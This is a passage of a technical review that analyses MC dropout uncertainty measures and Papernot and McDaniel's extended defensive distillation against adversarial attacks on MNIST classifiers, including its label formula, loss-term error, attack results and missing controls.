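Smith and Gal tested the distinction on MNIST by blending pairs of digits in two ways. They first averaged the pixels, which produces two faint digits on top of each other. They also used an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Averaging two codes and decoding the result gives an image that looks like a single, ambiguous digit. Predictive entropy rose along both kinds of blend wherever the class was unclear. Mutual information stayed roughly constant along the code blends but peaked clearly in the middle of the pixel blends, where the images don't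 look like training images. Smith and Gal found the same pattern in the halfway images for 3,000 random pairs of digits from different classes. In this test, only mutual information distinguished unfamiliar images from those that were only ambiguous.

Mutual information can't be larger than predictive entropy, because the entropy of a single pass can't be negative. Anything that makes the averaged prediction confident therefore also keeps mutual information low.

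### Softmax variance as a rough version of mutual information

Researchers had been using softmax variance to detect adversarial examples without much theory behind it, and Smith and Gal offered an explanation for why it seemed to work. Mutual information can also take the form

$$I = \sum_j \left( \frac{1}{N}\sum_n p_j^{(n)} \log p_j^{(n)} - \bar{p}_j \log \bar{p}_j \right)$$

They replaced $\log p$ with $p - 1$, the first term of its series around $p = 1$. Each bracket then contains squared probabilities and plain probabilities. The plain probabilities cancel, because the average of $p_j^{(n)}$ over the passes is $\bar{p}_j$, which leaves

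$$I \approx \sum_j \left( \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \left(p_j^{(n)}\right)^2 - \bar{p}_j^2 \right)$$

Each bracket is now the variance of one class's probability, so the whole sum is the softmax variance multiplied by the number of classes. Up to that factor, softmax variance is the leading term of mutual information.

The replacement is only accurate for probabilities close to 1. At $p = 0.01$, for instance, $\log p$ is −4.6 and $p - 1$ is −0.99. In the case where the passes contradict each other, the approximation gives 0.480 instead of 0.637. Expanding around the average probabilities instead gives

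$$I \approx \sum_j \frac{1}{2\bar{p}_j} \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \left(p_j^{(n)} - \bar{p}_j\right)^2$$

which shows where the two measures part ways. Mutual information gives extra weight to variation in a class with a low average probability, and softmax variance treats all classes alike. Still, both are zero when every pass gives the same probabilities and positive otherwise, so softmax variance is a reasonable cheap substitute for mutual information.

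### Why logit variance is different

Smith and Gal's expansion describes the variance of probabilities and doesn't hold for the variance of logits, as the calculation below shows. In each row, the logits of two classes alternate between two settings from pass to pass.

| Logits alternate between | Probability of the first class | Logit variance | Softmax variance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
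| (12, 0) and (6, 0) | 99.999% and 99.75% | 9 | 0.0000015 | 0.0008 |
| (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | 73% and 27% | 1 | 0.053 | 0.111 |
| (20, 10) and (10, 0) | 99.995% both times | 50 | 0 | 0 |

If two passes on an image give logits of (12, 0) and (6, 0), both predict the first class with near-certainty, yet the logit variance is 9. If two passes on another image give (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the predicted class changes between passes, but the logit variance is only 1. Logit variance would therefore rank the first image as more uncertain, while mutual information and softmax variance would rank the second as more uncertain.

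In the row with (20, 10) and (10, 0), both logits shift by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change, yet this row has the largest logit variance. Logit variance also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying them all by 10 multiplies the variance by 100 without changing any predicted class. This makes logit variances hard to compare between networks, particularly if one was trained at a high temperature and has unusually large logits.

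Logit variance has an advantage when the softmax is saturated, because softmax variance is then close to zero for almost every image. In the example with (12, 0) and (6, 0), the winning margin halves when different neurons drop out. Only the logits show how much a score depends on particular neurons, but this dependence is different from uncertainty about the answer.

### Whether the spread deserves to be called uncertainty

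With dropout only before the last layer, the spread has a simple formula. Let $h_k$ be the output of neuron $k$ and $w_{jk}$ its weight towards class $j$. If each pass switches off each neuron with probability one half, and doubles the neurons that remain to keep the average the same, then

$$\text{variance of logit } j = \sum_k w_{jk}^2\, h_k^2$$

If a single neuron contributes all of a logit of 8, the logit is 16 on half the passes and 0 on the other half, and its variance is 64. If eight neurons contribute 1 each, the variance is 8. The variance therefore directly measures how large the contributions are and how few neurons they come from. The number of similar training images can affect it only indirectly, through the weights and neuron outputs that training produced.

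The variance also depends on the dropout rate. For the same weights, switching off a tenth of the neurons gives one ninth of the variance that switching off half gives. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) concludes that the method is "essentially non-Bayesian". It objects that users normally choose the dropout rate by hand, for instance to get the best accuracy, whereas a posterior should come from the data. It also points out that the dropout distribution contains only the trained weights with some of them set to zero. In a test with ten weights, none of the 1,024 such combinations matched the true model, so MC dropout gave that model a probability of zero, while every Gaussian approximation tested gave it a positive density.

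Any finite collection of networks, including an ensemble of separately trained ones, gives the true model zero probability, yet an average over the collection can still be useful. A stronger objection is that the positions of the 1,024 combinations follow from the rule of setting weights to zero, and they form the same pattern whether the true posterior has one peak or several.

There is some evidence that training partly compensates for the choice of dropout rate. Gal and Ghahramani compared rates of 0.1 and 0.2 on one small dataset. The higher rate gave more spread at first, but by the end of training the two were almost indistinguishable. In *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser tried rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on artificial classification problems and found little effect except in their smallest networks.

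A more direct test is to compare MC dropout with methods that should approximate the posterior more accurately. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) did this in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*. They generated 15, 50 or 150 training points from a known wavy curve at two noise levels, with no points in the middle of the range. They then fitted the points with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled with a slower and more exact method, and a small network with MC dropout. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons and a dropout rate of 0.15.

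The Gaussian process and the Bayesian network both had wider error bands in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The MC dropout band had roughly the same width everywhere, and adding noise widened it by a similar amount in all regions. Four random initialisations of the network gave different curves with the same flat pattern of variance. Djupskås and colleagues then compared MC dropout with the Gaussian process on a two-dimensional surface with a hole in the training data. The dropout network made large errors inside the hole, but its variance was no higher than elsewhere.

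Pooling the passes of several networks with different initialisations restored some of the expected shape of the uncertainty. Separately trained networks disagree most where there are few data, and dropout within one network doesn't reproduce that disagreement. However, pooling requires training several networks, which MC dropout was meant to avoid.

These were small regression problems, and Djupskås and colleagues say that rejecting the method completely would take more experiments. They also applied dropout only to the hidden layers, but Gal and Ghahramani's mathematical result assumes it before every layer of weights, including the first. In Gal and Ghahramani's original experiments, on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, the spread did grow as the network extrapolated beyond the data. Those networks were far larger, with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 neurons.

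The choice of neuron partly explains this growth in spread, which appeared with ReLU neurons. These pass on any positive input unchanged, so their outputs can keep growing as the input moves away from the data. With tanh neurons, whose outputs level off, the spread stayed bounded. Both results fit the variance formula, in which the spread grows only if the neuron outputs do. The increase reflects how far the input lies in the direction the network happens to extrapolate, and isn't caused by a lack of data.

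A network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons can't be most uncertain in the middle of a gap, however it is trained. Each $h_k$ is a convex function of the input, meaning that along a straight line it can bend upwards but never downwards. The same holds for $h_k^2$ and for the sum in the variance formula. Between two points, a convex curve never rises above the higher of its two ends, so the variance inside a gap can't exceed the larger of its values at the edges.

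Deeper networks don't have this restriction, but they seem to behave similarly. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) placed two clusters of points in a five-dimensional space and compared uncertainty along the line between them. An exact Gaussian process was less certain between the clusters, while MC dropout was often more certain there than at the clusters themselves. A theorem in the paper implies that wide enough deeper networks could represent any pattern of averages and spreads. The trained networks still underestimated the uncertainty between the clusters, so training evidently doesn't find the weights that would represent it correctly.

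*Uncertainty Tube Visualization of Particle Trajectories* (2025) describes a milder version of the problem on a practical task. MC dropout gave higher uncertainty than an ensemble of separately trained networks where the ensemble's was low, and lower uncertainty in a region where the ensemble's was high. Its uncertainty still varied, but over a narrower range than the ensemble's.

Grefsrud and colleagues provide the closest test for classifiers. They made two classes of points in a plane that overlap so much that even someone who knew the exact distributions could classify only about 74% correctly, and the remaining errors are purely aleatoric. Near the training data, the averaged probabilities from MC dropout and the five other methods they tried matched the true class frequencies well. Far from the data, a ReLU network with MC dropout gave one class a probability near 1, with a spread near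 zero, because the logits there are so far apart that removing neurons changes their size but not their order. The variance formula implies that logit variance should increase in such a region while softmax variance approaches zero, so an image can look unfamiliar by one measure and familiar by the other.

The spread of outputs across random passes is a real property of the network, and it can be informative near the training data. Calling it epistemic uncertainty assumes that it rises where data are missing, and that assumption needs to be checked for each network and each measure.

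### Cost and the number of passes

Part of the case for MC dropout has always been that it needs only one network, trained in the ordinary way. Gal and Ghahramani noted that competing approximations doubled the number of parameters and took longer to train. They compared MC dropout with two of these on ten regression datasets, measuring how accurate the predictions were and how well the stated uncertainty fitted the errors. MC dropout matched or beat both on almost every dataset. However, they drew the test points at random from the same data as the training points, so a method could score well by giving every prediction the same error band, if its width fitted the errors on average.

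Engineers still use Monte Carlo dropout for practical reasons. *Multi-Objective Optimization Under Uncertainty of Part Quality in Fused Filament Fabrication* (2026), a study of 3D printing, cites its simplicity and says it takes about as much computation as a standard network. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) notes that it avoids storing several networks. However, the paper also says that the dropout rate needs tuning for each dataset and that the passes tend to be correlated, which reduces the variety of functions they represent.

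The passes are independent, so a computer with enough capacity can run them all at once in about the time one pass takes. On limited hardware this may be impossible, and then MC dropout is clearly slower than a single prediction, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out. Restricting dropout to the last layers reduces the extra computation, because everything before the first dropout layer gives the same output on every pass and only has to run once. Smith and Gal restricted dropout this way in a large pre-trained image network that they adapted to tell cats from dogs.

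Published experiments vary widely in the number of passes. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw their plots, but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate of the average and the spread. Smith and Gal used 20 on images of cats and dogs. Grefsrud and colleagues used 200, and found no significant difference with 50 or 500.

If the outputs are normally distributed, a variance estimated from $N$ passes has a typical relative error of about $\sqrt{2/(N-1)}$, which is 47% for 10 passes, 32% for 20, 14% for 100 and 10% for 200. These errors mostly cancel in averages over thousands of test points, which Grefsrud and colleagues compared, but not for a single image. With 10 passes, two images whose true variances differ by a third could easily come out in the wrong order. Using the spread to label or flag individual images therefore requires considerably more passes than computing an averaged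 prediction.

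## Replacing softmax labels with uncertainty labels and an outlier class

Papernot and McDaniel measure the spread of a network's scores on the training images only, and use it to write new labels. Part of each label goes to an outlier class, an idea from two earlier defences. Hosseini, Chen and colleagues gave a classifier an extra output called NULL (*Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, 2017). They trained it on adversarial examples whose labels gave NULL a higher probability when the input had been changed more. In the other defence, which Papernot and McDaniel had helped design, the defender attacks a trained network, puts all the resulting adversarial examples in one extra class, and trains a new network on the enlarged dataset.

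Both defences need adversarial examples during training, so the network may learn to recognise only the attacks it has seen. Carlini and Wagner re-tested the second defence in 2017, training it on examples from their own attack. On MNIST, the defence flagged 98.5% of new adversarial examples made against an unprotected network. When they attacked the protected network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average L2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. On CIFAR-10, catching 70% of the adversarial images meant wrongly flagging 40% of the ordinary ones, even without an adaptive attack.

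Extended defensive distillation keeps the extra class but needs no adversarial examples. The spread of the first model's scores on each clean training image determines how much probability the outlier class gets.

### From dropout passes to labels

On MNIST, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Train the first model on the images and their ordinary labels, with the softmax at $T = 1$.
2. Leave dropout on and run every training image through this model $N$ times. The main experiments use 20 passes, and dropout removes each input pixel with probability 0.2 and each output of the last convolutional layer with probability 0.5.
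3. Compute the logit variance of each image.
4. Divide each variance by the largest one in the training set, and use the result to write a label with eleven entries.
5. Train the distilled model, which has eleven outputs, on the same images with the new labels. Deploy it with dropout off.

Papernot and McDaniel fix $T = 1$ at all times in their text and present this as a difference from the original method, but the caption of their overview figure gives the temperature in the last step as 1 or more. The text is probably right, since a higher training temperature would let the logits grow again, as they did in the original method.

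Because dropout also removes input pixels, the variance partly measures how much the scores depend on particular inked pixels. Removing a black background pixel changes nothing, because its value is already zero. A heavily inked digit has more nonzero pixels for dropout to remove, so it could get a higher variance than a thin one even if both are easy to read.

Papernot and McDaniel write $\sigma(x)$ for the variance of image $x$ (not for its standard deviation, as is usual). If $r(x)$ is that variance divided by the largest in the training set, the label is

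$$k_j(x) = \begin{cases} 1 - \alpha\, r(x) & \text{if } j \text{ is the correct class} \\ \alpha\, r(x) & \text{if } j \text{ is the outlier class} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how much weight the uncertainty gets, and the main experiments use 0.9. The correct class comes from the original dataset, not from the first model's prediction. In the original defensive distillation, when the first model misclassified an image, the distilled model learned the error.

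Fitting each label exactly requires a gap of $\ln\frac{1 - \alpha r}{\alpha r}$ between the correct class's logit and the outlier logit. The last column of this table gives that gap.

| Relative variance $r$ | Correct class | Outlier class | Best-fitting logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 2.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.54 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | −2.2 |

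A training image with a relative variance of 0.6 is an unaltered digit, but its label favours the outlier class. A distilled model that fits the label will therefore classify the image as an outlier instead of a digit.

The two entries are equal at the tipping point, so $\alpha r = 1 - \alpha r$ and $r = 0.5/\alpha$, which is about 0.56 for $\alpha = 0.9$. Relative variance can't exceed 1, so if $\alpha$ is below 0.5, the outlier class still gets some probability but never the largest share of any label. The distilled model could then predict "outlier" only by extrapolating from these smaller shares to inputs unlike any in its training set.

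The natural upper limit for $\alpha$ is 1. With $\alpha = 1.2$, the most uncertain image would get a label of −0.2 for its correct class. The cross-entropy loss would then fall without limit as the network's probability for that class approached zero. Papernot and McDaniel warn that if $\alpha$ is too large, the distilled model classifies every input as an outlier.

### One extreme image changes every label

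Dividing by the largest variance makes all the labels depend on a single image. Suppose a typical training image has a variance of 5, and a few hundred unusual ones have variances from 30 up to the maximum of 50. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the typical image gets an outlier label of 0.09, and the unusual ones get between 0.54 and 0.90. Adding one badly smudged digit with a variance of 500 would reduce all of these labels tenfold, to at most 0.09, and the smudged digit would be the only image labelled mostly as an outlier. Dividing by a high percentile of the variances and capping the result at 1 would avoid this.

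Sampling error adds to the problem. With 20 passes, it is typically about 32% for a single logit. Summing over ten classes would reduce this to about 10% if the logits varied independently, but they share the same dropped neurons, so the true error is probably in between. An image with a true relative variance of 0.6 could easily fall on either side of the tipping point. The largest of tens of thousands of noisy estimates is also likely to be too high, which shrinks all the other labels a little.

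Dividing by the largest variance keeps the outlier labels from depending on the overall scale of the logits, because the largest variance grows in proportion with the rest. But within one network, an image can still have high logit variance, and so get a high outlier label, even when its class probabilities barely change between passes.

### Whether hard images should keep their labels

Teaching a network to reject some of its training images may not harm it, as some recent evidence suggests that difficult images can do more harm than good. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied adversarial training, in which the defender attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-10 and another without the 5,000 hardest images. The first classified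 up to 100% of those images correctly, and the second 0%. When they left out easy images instead, the network still classified many of them correctly. They concluded that the network can only memorise the hard ones.

Their remedy uses almost the same formula as extended defensive distillation. Over the first 90 epochs (passes through the training set), they record how often the network misclassifies each clean image and rescale this to a difficulty between 0 and 1. They then lower the correct class's probability in proportion to the difficulty. The main difference is that they divide the lost probability equally among the wrong classes, since they have no outlier class. Their difficulty score is also less sensitive to one extreme image, because the misclassification rate cannot exceed 100%.

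The table shows the accuracy of their networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Adaptive auto attack (A³) is the stronger of the two attacks. Uniform smoothing takes the same amount of probability from every image's correct class, equal to the average amount the proportional method takes.

| Added to adversarial training | CIFAR-10: clean, PGD, A³ | SVHN: clean, PGD, A³ |
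|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.19%, 56.44%, 51.80% | 92.96%, 52.88%, 35.20% |
| Removing the hardest 10% | 86.44%, 56.18%, 52.56% | 92.68%, 55.52%, 40.87% |
| Uniform smoothing | 86.96%, 57.20%, 51.99% | 92.65%, 66.20%, 38.44% |
| Smoothing by difficulty | 87.13%, 58.43%, 54.03% | 92.94%, 76.53%, 42.01% |

On CIFAR-10 under A³, uniform smoothing gains 0.2 points and smoothing by difficulty gains 2.2, so how the smoothing is distributed across images seems to matter. On SVHN, smoothing by difficulty gains almost 24 points under PGD but only about 7 under A³, so most of the apparent gain came from PGD being a weak attack.

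This supports Papernot and McDaniel's labels only indirectly. Lee and colleagues found that removing hard images helps less as the attacks used in training get weaker, and extended defensive distillation doesn't train on attacks. Lee and colleagues also measured difficulty by mistakes, whereas logit variance can be high even for an image that the network classifies correctly on every pass.

For ordinary training, *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* (2020) proposes smoothing each label more when the network is less confident about the image. It takes the confidence from a running average of predictions, which avoids training a separate first model.

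### The extra loss term

Papernot and McDaniel expected the outlier class to help against attacks that make fairly large changes, such as FGM and JSMA. For the smaller changes that the AdaDelta attack makes, they added a term to the distilled model's training loss. Let $m$ be the highest logit among the wrong digits minus the logit of the correct one, leaving out the outlier class. The term as printed is

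$$-\gamma \cdot \max(m, \kappa)$$

with $\gamma = 0.0005$ and $\kappa = 40$.

As printed, the term can't work as intended. If the correct digit has a logit of 9 and the runner-up has 5, then $m = -4$, the maximum is 40, and the term equals −0.02. It has the same value for every image on which $m$ is below 40, so its gradient is zero and it has no effect on training. When a wrong digit's logit exceeds the correct one's by more than 40, the term falls as $m$ rises, so minimising the loss would push the network to make the error worse.

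The formula closely resembles the one in the Carlini-Wagner attack, where the attacker wants an image to end up in a target class $t$. In Carlini and Wagner's version, the attacker minimises

$$\max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

This falls as the target class pulls ahead, and stops falling once its lead reaches $\kappa$. A defender could use the same expression with the correct class as the target. The loss term would then be

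$$\gamma \cdot \max(m, -\kappa) = -\gamma \cdot \min(-m, \kappa)$$

The right-hand form has the same leading minus sign and the same positive $\kappa$ as the printed term, which may be how the mistake arose. In the example with logits of 9 and 5, this version has a useful gradient and raises the correct digit's lead from 4 until it reaches 40.

This reading of Papernot and McDaniel is an inference, but it fits their description. They write that $\kappa$ prevents "unnecessary extrema during optimization", which makes sense for a cap on the lead. They also chose $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ by trying many combinations, and if the term had been constant, those runs would have differed only by chance.

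The corrected term would be weak at first. Cross-entropy lowers a wrong digit's logit with a gradient equal to that digit's probability, while the extra term's gradient is a constant 0.0005. The extra term therefore has the larger effect only once the runner-up's probability falls below 0.0005, when its logit is roughly 7.5 below the correct digit's. After that, the extra term keeps widening the gap even though cross-entropy has nearly stopped doing so.

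A wider gap makes attacks harder only if the boundaries between the digits move too, and a network could satisfy the term just by scaling up its digit logits. The formula doesn't determine whether training moves the boundaries.

### What the new labels keep and lose

Softmax labels distinguish a 7 that looks a little like a 1 from a 7 that looks a little like a 9, but if the two images have the same logit variance, their uncertainty labels are identical. The new label contains only one number that wasn't in the original dataset.

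Papernot and colleagues had argued in 2016 that this information about similar classes made defensive distillation work, so leaving it out is a considerable change. The omission may have done little harm, since defensive distillation's apparent robustness came mostly from saturated outputs. Unlike a softmax label, the new label can indicate whether the first model's scores stay stable when parts of the model are missing.

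By contrast, Gurau, Bewley and Posner (2018), in *Dropout Distillation for Efficiently Estimating Model Confidence*, ran each CIFAR-10 training image through a network 100 times with dropout on, averaged the logits, and trained a second network of the same design to match both the averages and the true labels. They describe this as an alternative to raising the temperature. The averages keep the similarities between classes but discard the spread across the 100 passes. The second network reached 90% accuracy, against 87% for the first, and was less overconfident, with 38% of its predictions above 0.95 confidence, compared with 77% for the first. The study aimed to improve confidence estimates and did not propose a defence against attacks.

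The uncertainty labels avoid the cause of saturation in the original method, because neither model trains at a high temperature. They also train the network to keep the correct class's probability below 1. If an image's outlier label is 0.09, the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds the outlier logit by 2.3.

The gaps to the wrong digits have no such limit, because those digits have labels of zero and cross-entropy keeps falling slightly as the gaps grow. The corrected loss term would also push each gap to grow until it reached 40, where a wrong digit has a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-18}$. A 32-bit floating-point number can still represent that probability, but not the gradients of around $10^{-52}$ that defensive distillation could produce.

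Ordinary label smoothing, by contrast, gives every wrong class the same small share for every image, which limits all the gaps. It can also cause attacks to miss adversarial examples that exist. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained this way kept 74.83% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, but only 0.15% under a version that restarts from more varied points.

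The outlier class can divert an attack too. FGM, when it has no target class, follows the gradient of the loss for the correct class $l$:

$$\nabla(-\log p_l) = \sum_{j \neq l} p_j \left(\nabla z_j - \nabla z_l\right)$$

Every other class pulls the image towards itself in proportion to its probability. If the outlier class has a probability of 0.09 and each wrong digit has 0.00001, nearly all the pull is towards the outlier class. The gradient is still nonzero and correct, but following it leads to the outcome the defender wants, which is useless to the attacker. An attacker who knows about the defence can leave the outlier class out of the sum or target a wrong digit. Papernot and McDaniel targeted real digits with JSMA and AdaDelta, so this diversion matters mainly for their FGM results.

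### Uncertainty in training and in use

The deployed model runs each image once, without dropout, so it always gives the same image the same eleven probabilities. It does not measure how its scores vary. The first model's variance affected the deployed model's weights through the labels, and the first model is not needed after training.

The model takes little computation to run because the 20 passes per image are done only once, to label the dataset. A training step takes roughly as much computation as three forward passes, so the labelling takes about two thirds as much as the ten epochs for which Papernot and McDaniel trained the distilled model. A detector that measures uncertainty in use has to repeat its passes for every new image. A deterministic model is also easier to evaluate, because an attacker can compute its exact gradient without averaging over random runs.

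The disadvantage is that the outlier probability for a new image is only a prediction of how uncertain the first model would have been, based on the training images it was uncertain about. The distilled model can give a low outlier probability to an attacker's image even if the first model's passes would disagree strongly on it, and the distilled model runs no such passes to reveal the disagreement.

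The outlier class also shares a softmax with the digits, so raising any digit's logit lowers the outlier probability. Suppose the correct digit has a logit of 9 and the outlier class has 6.7, which gives the outlier class about 9%. If an attacker raises a wrong digit's logit to 15 and changes nothing else, the outlier probability falls to about 0.025%, even though the attacker hasn't made the image look less unusual.

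Later methods train networks to estimate uncertainty explicitly in a single pass. *Real-Time Uncertainty Estimation in Computer Vision via Uncertainty-Aware Distribution Distillation* (2020) describes a deterministic network that learns from a dropout network's sampled predictions and outputs both an average prediction and an uncertainty. *Generalized Bayesian Posterior Expectation Distillation for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) adds one output to the usual class outputs, as Papernot and McDaniel do, but trains it to predict the average entropy of the first model's individual predictions. Subtracting this output from the entropy of the class probabilities gives an estimate of mutual information. Because the extra output isn't a class, a high score for one digit doesn't automatically lower it. But it is learned, so it could be wrong on inputs unlike the training data.

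Extended defensive distillation is meant to defend against adversarial inputs, but the distilled model trains only on clean images. Its only examples of high outlier probability are the clean images with unusually variable scores. To flag an adversarial 7, it has to generalise from odd but genuine digits to a normal-looking digit with small changes to its pixels. This works only if the first model is uncertain about adversarial images and the distilled model has learned a notion of uncertainty that extends to them.

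The labels give the distilled model little guidance on inputs more extreme than the training set. The most uncertain training image gets an outlier label of 0.9, whatever its absolute variance. The first model has also trained on all these images, so its scores probably vary less on them than on new ones. If an adversarial image would have ten times the variance of any training image, the labels don't show what the distilled model should output for it.

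Other work on distilling uncertainty has used extra training inputs to fill this gap. *Efficient Evaluation-Time Uncertainty Estimation by Improved Distillation* (2019) distinguishes natural unfamiliar inputs, such as a photo of a car given to a network that tells cats from dogs, from unnatural ones that almost never occur in ordinary data. It describes the unnatural ones as important for defending against attacks. It cites one earlier method that covered natural inputs by adding a large set of unlabelled images, and another that covered unnatural inputs by using adversarial training.

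Papernot and McDaniel also suggest combining their method with adversarial training, so that the distilled model learns to map adversarial examples to the correct class or the outlier class. But the defender would then have to generate adversarial examples, and Papernot and McDaniel consider avoiding this the method's most appealing feature.

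## How the uncertainty-labelled classifier performed

Papernot and McDaniel tested extended defensive distillation only on MNIST, with a small convolutional network from the tutorials of cleverhans, a software library for attacking and defending classifiers. They trained the distilled model for ten epochs on labels from 20 dropout passes, with $\alpha = 0.9$. It classified 97.28% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 98.41% for the same network trained for the same number of epochs without the defence. It assigned fewer than 1% of the ordinary images to the outlier class.

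These figures suggest that the outlier class didn't mainly catch images that the network would otherwise have misclassified. The defended network got 2.72% of the images wrong, and rejections account for less than one percentage point of that. It therefore gave a wrong digit to more than 1.7% of images, compared with 1.59% for the undefended network. If the outlier class had mainly caught would-be mistakes, the defended network should have the lower rate.

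### Results with full access to the network

Suppose an attacker alters an image of a 7. Papernot and McDaniel count the input as recovered if the network still classifies it as a 7, and as detected if the network classifies it as an outlier. If the network outputs any other digit, the attack has succeeded. They judge the defence by the combined share of inputs that are recovered or detected.

The recovered share is ambiguous because the network's output also stays at 7 when an attack fails to find a useful change. Gradient masking would therefore raise this share just as real robustness would.

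Without the defence, FGM fooled the network on 90.8% of images, JSMA on 92.2% and AdaDelta on 96.0%. Papernot and McDaniel report the defended network's results as curves, without matching percentages. The curves plot the share of inputs handled correctly against the average L2 size of the changes that fooled the network. Because that average excludes failed attempts, the curves don't show how often an attacker would succeed with a fixed limit on the size of the change.

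The network recovered or detected a large share of FGM and JSMA inputs with changes below an L2 size of 4, and did worse as the changes grew. Shifting every pixel by about 0.14 gives a size of 4. The shift of 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used has a size of up to 7 and leaves the digits legible. Papernot and McDaniel found that changes above 5 began to alter the digit itself in their images, for example by partly erasing it or making the wrong digit show through faintly. This is a fair reason not to count such images against the defence, but it probably applies less to FGM, whose changes don't add a second digit.

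AdaDelta still evaded the defence when $\kappa$ was between 2 and 2.5, a range the paper calls an evasion window. The paper doesn't define $\kappa$ for this attack. In the Carlini-Wagner attack it is the confidence margin, but the values would also fit the L2 size of the change to the input. If it is the L2 size, AdaDelta beat the defence with changes about as small as those that fool an undefended network, where the Carlini-Wagner attack needs an average of about 2.

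The window's upper end is also odd, because an attacker allowed a larger change or a larger margin can always use a smaller one. If AdaDelta succeeded less often above 2.5, its search was probably going wrong at those settings.

### Which attacks had to avoid the outlier class

JSMA and AdaDelta each targeted a randomly chosen wrong digit. With full access to the defended network, both attacks had to raise the target digit's score above both the correct digit's score and the outlier score, so they were partly adapted to the outlier class even though they weren't specially designed for it.

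FGM had no such target, so the outlier class could divert it, and its failures are poor evidence that turning a 7 into a 4 is hard. A targeted version would have needed no more computation. To reach class $t$, it lowers $-\log p_t$, whose gradient is

$$\nabla(-\log p_t) = \sum_{j \neq t} p_j \left(\nabla z_j - \nabla z_t\right)$$

If the network assigns probability 0.91 to the correct digit and 0.09 to the outlier class, a small step against the targeted gradient lowers a weighted average of those two logits relative to the target's logit. The targeted gradient stays large when the network is almost certain of the correct digit, whereas the untargeted gradient vanishes. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that TGSM, a simple targeted attack, defeats the original defensive distillation, and attributes this to the targeting rather than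 to sophistication.

### The effect of α and of the number of passes

Papernot and McDaniel plotted the effect of their settings only for FGM. Raising $\alpha$ increased the share of inputs that the network recovered or detected, but from $\alpha = 1$ upwards it also sent more ordinary images to the outlier class. A larger $\alpha$ raises the outlier probability in every label, so the same trend could appear even if the labels were unrelated to uncertainty.

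More dropout passes also helped, but only up to about 20. This plateau suggests that the distilled model makes little use of a more precise variance estimate. Papernot and McDaniel explain it by saying that the estimate has converged by then, but 20 passes still leave a large sampling error for an individual image.

The improvement below 20 passes may come from a change in the average size of the outlier labels rather than from more accurate uncertainty estimates. If all 60,000 training images had the same true variance in a single, normally distributed logit, the labels would contain no information about uncertainty, but their average would still depend on the number of passes. This is because the procedure divides every estimate by the largest one, which among so many images would be far too high by chance. With 5 passes, the largest estimate would be about seven times the true variance,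 and the average label would be about 0.13. With 20 passes, it would be about three times the true variance, and the average label would be about 0.30.

Using more passes therefore raises the outlier labels across the whole training set, as increasing $\alpha$ does. The effect is smaller if the images really differ in variance. An experiment could remove this effect by adjusting $\alpha$ to keep the average outlier label constant as the number of passes changes.

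### The black-box tests and gradient masking

Transferred attacks had broken the original defence, so Papernot and McDaniel tried them on the new one. They trained substitute networks with the same architecture and data as the target, some undefended and some with the same defence. With either kind of substitute, the target misclassified about as many transferred inputs as inputs from direct attacks, and it assigned slightly more of the transferred inputs to the outlier class. Papernot and McDaniel concluded that the defence is less likely to suffer from gradient masking.

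The result counts against the most obvious form of masking, in which transferred attacks do much better than direct ones. But direct attacks on an unmasked network should clearly outperform transferred ones, as they did on the networks of Mądry and colleagues. Here direct attacks did almost no better, even though they had access to the target's weights and its outlier class, which an undefended substitute doesn't have.

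Knowledge of the defended network can determine whether an attack succeeds. Carlini and Wagner, for example, broke an earlier outlier class by attacking the defended network directly. Similar rates for direct and transferred attacks could therefore mean either that the 2017 network had no gradient masking or that the direct attacks on it were weak.

The transferred attacks may also have been too small to succeed often. Carlini and Wagner's attacks needed an average L2 size of 5.1 to transfer between unprotected MNIST networks, while Papernot and McDaniel report good protection against FGM and JSMA at sizes below 4. The comparison is rough, because Carlini and Wagner's two networks were trained on different data, which makes transfer harder. Papernot and McDaniel don't report how many of the same transferred inputs fooled a second undefended network, which would have shown whether the attacks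 were too small.

In their 2016 paper on optimisation attacks, Carlini and Wagner advised defenders to start with a direct L2 attack, because a defence that stops it will also stop their other attacks. Of Papernot and McDaniel's attacks, AdaDelta is the closest to this, but they ran it on fewer images than FGM because of the computation it needs, so its results are noisier. They also don't report how they set the constant that balances fooling the network against keeping the change small. Carlini and Wagner search for a suitable value, since one that is too low leaves the image in its original class. Papernot and McDaniel call their evaluation preliminary.

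### Missing controls

The 2017 variant combines an outlier class, a different outlier probability for each image, and an extra loss term. Papernot and McDaniel tested them only together, so we can't tell from their results which one was responsible for the variant's performance.

One control would give every training image the same outlier probability, for instance 0.09. This needs no random passes, and an untargeted FGM attack would still tend to move images towards the outlier class. Another would shuffle the measured probabilities among the images, which keeps the values but breaks their connection with uncertainty. If a network trained with either control did as well as the original, the variance measurements would be unnecessary.

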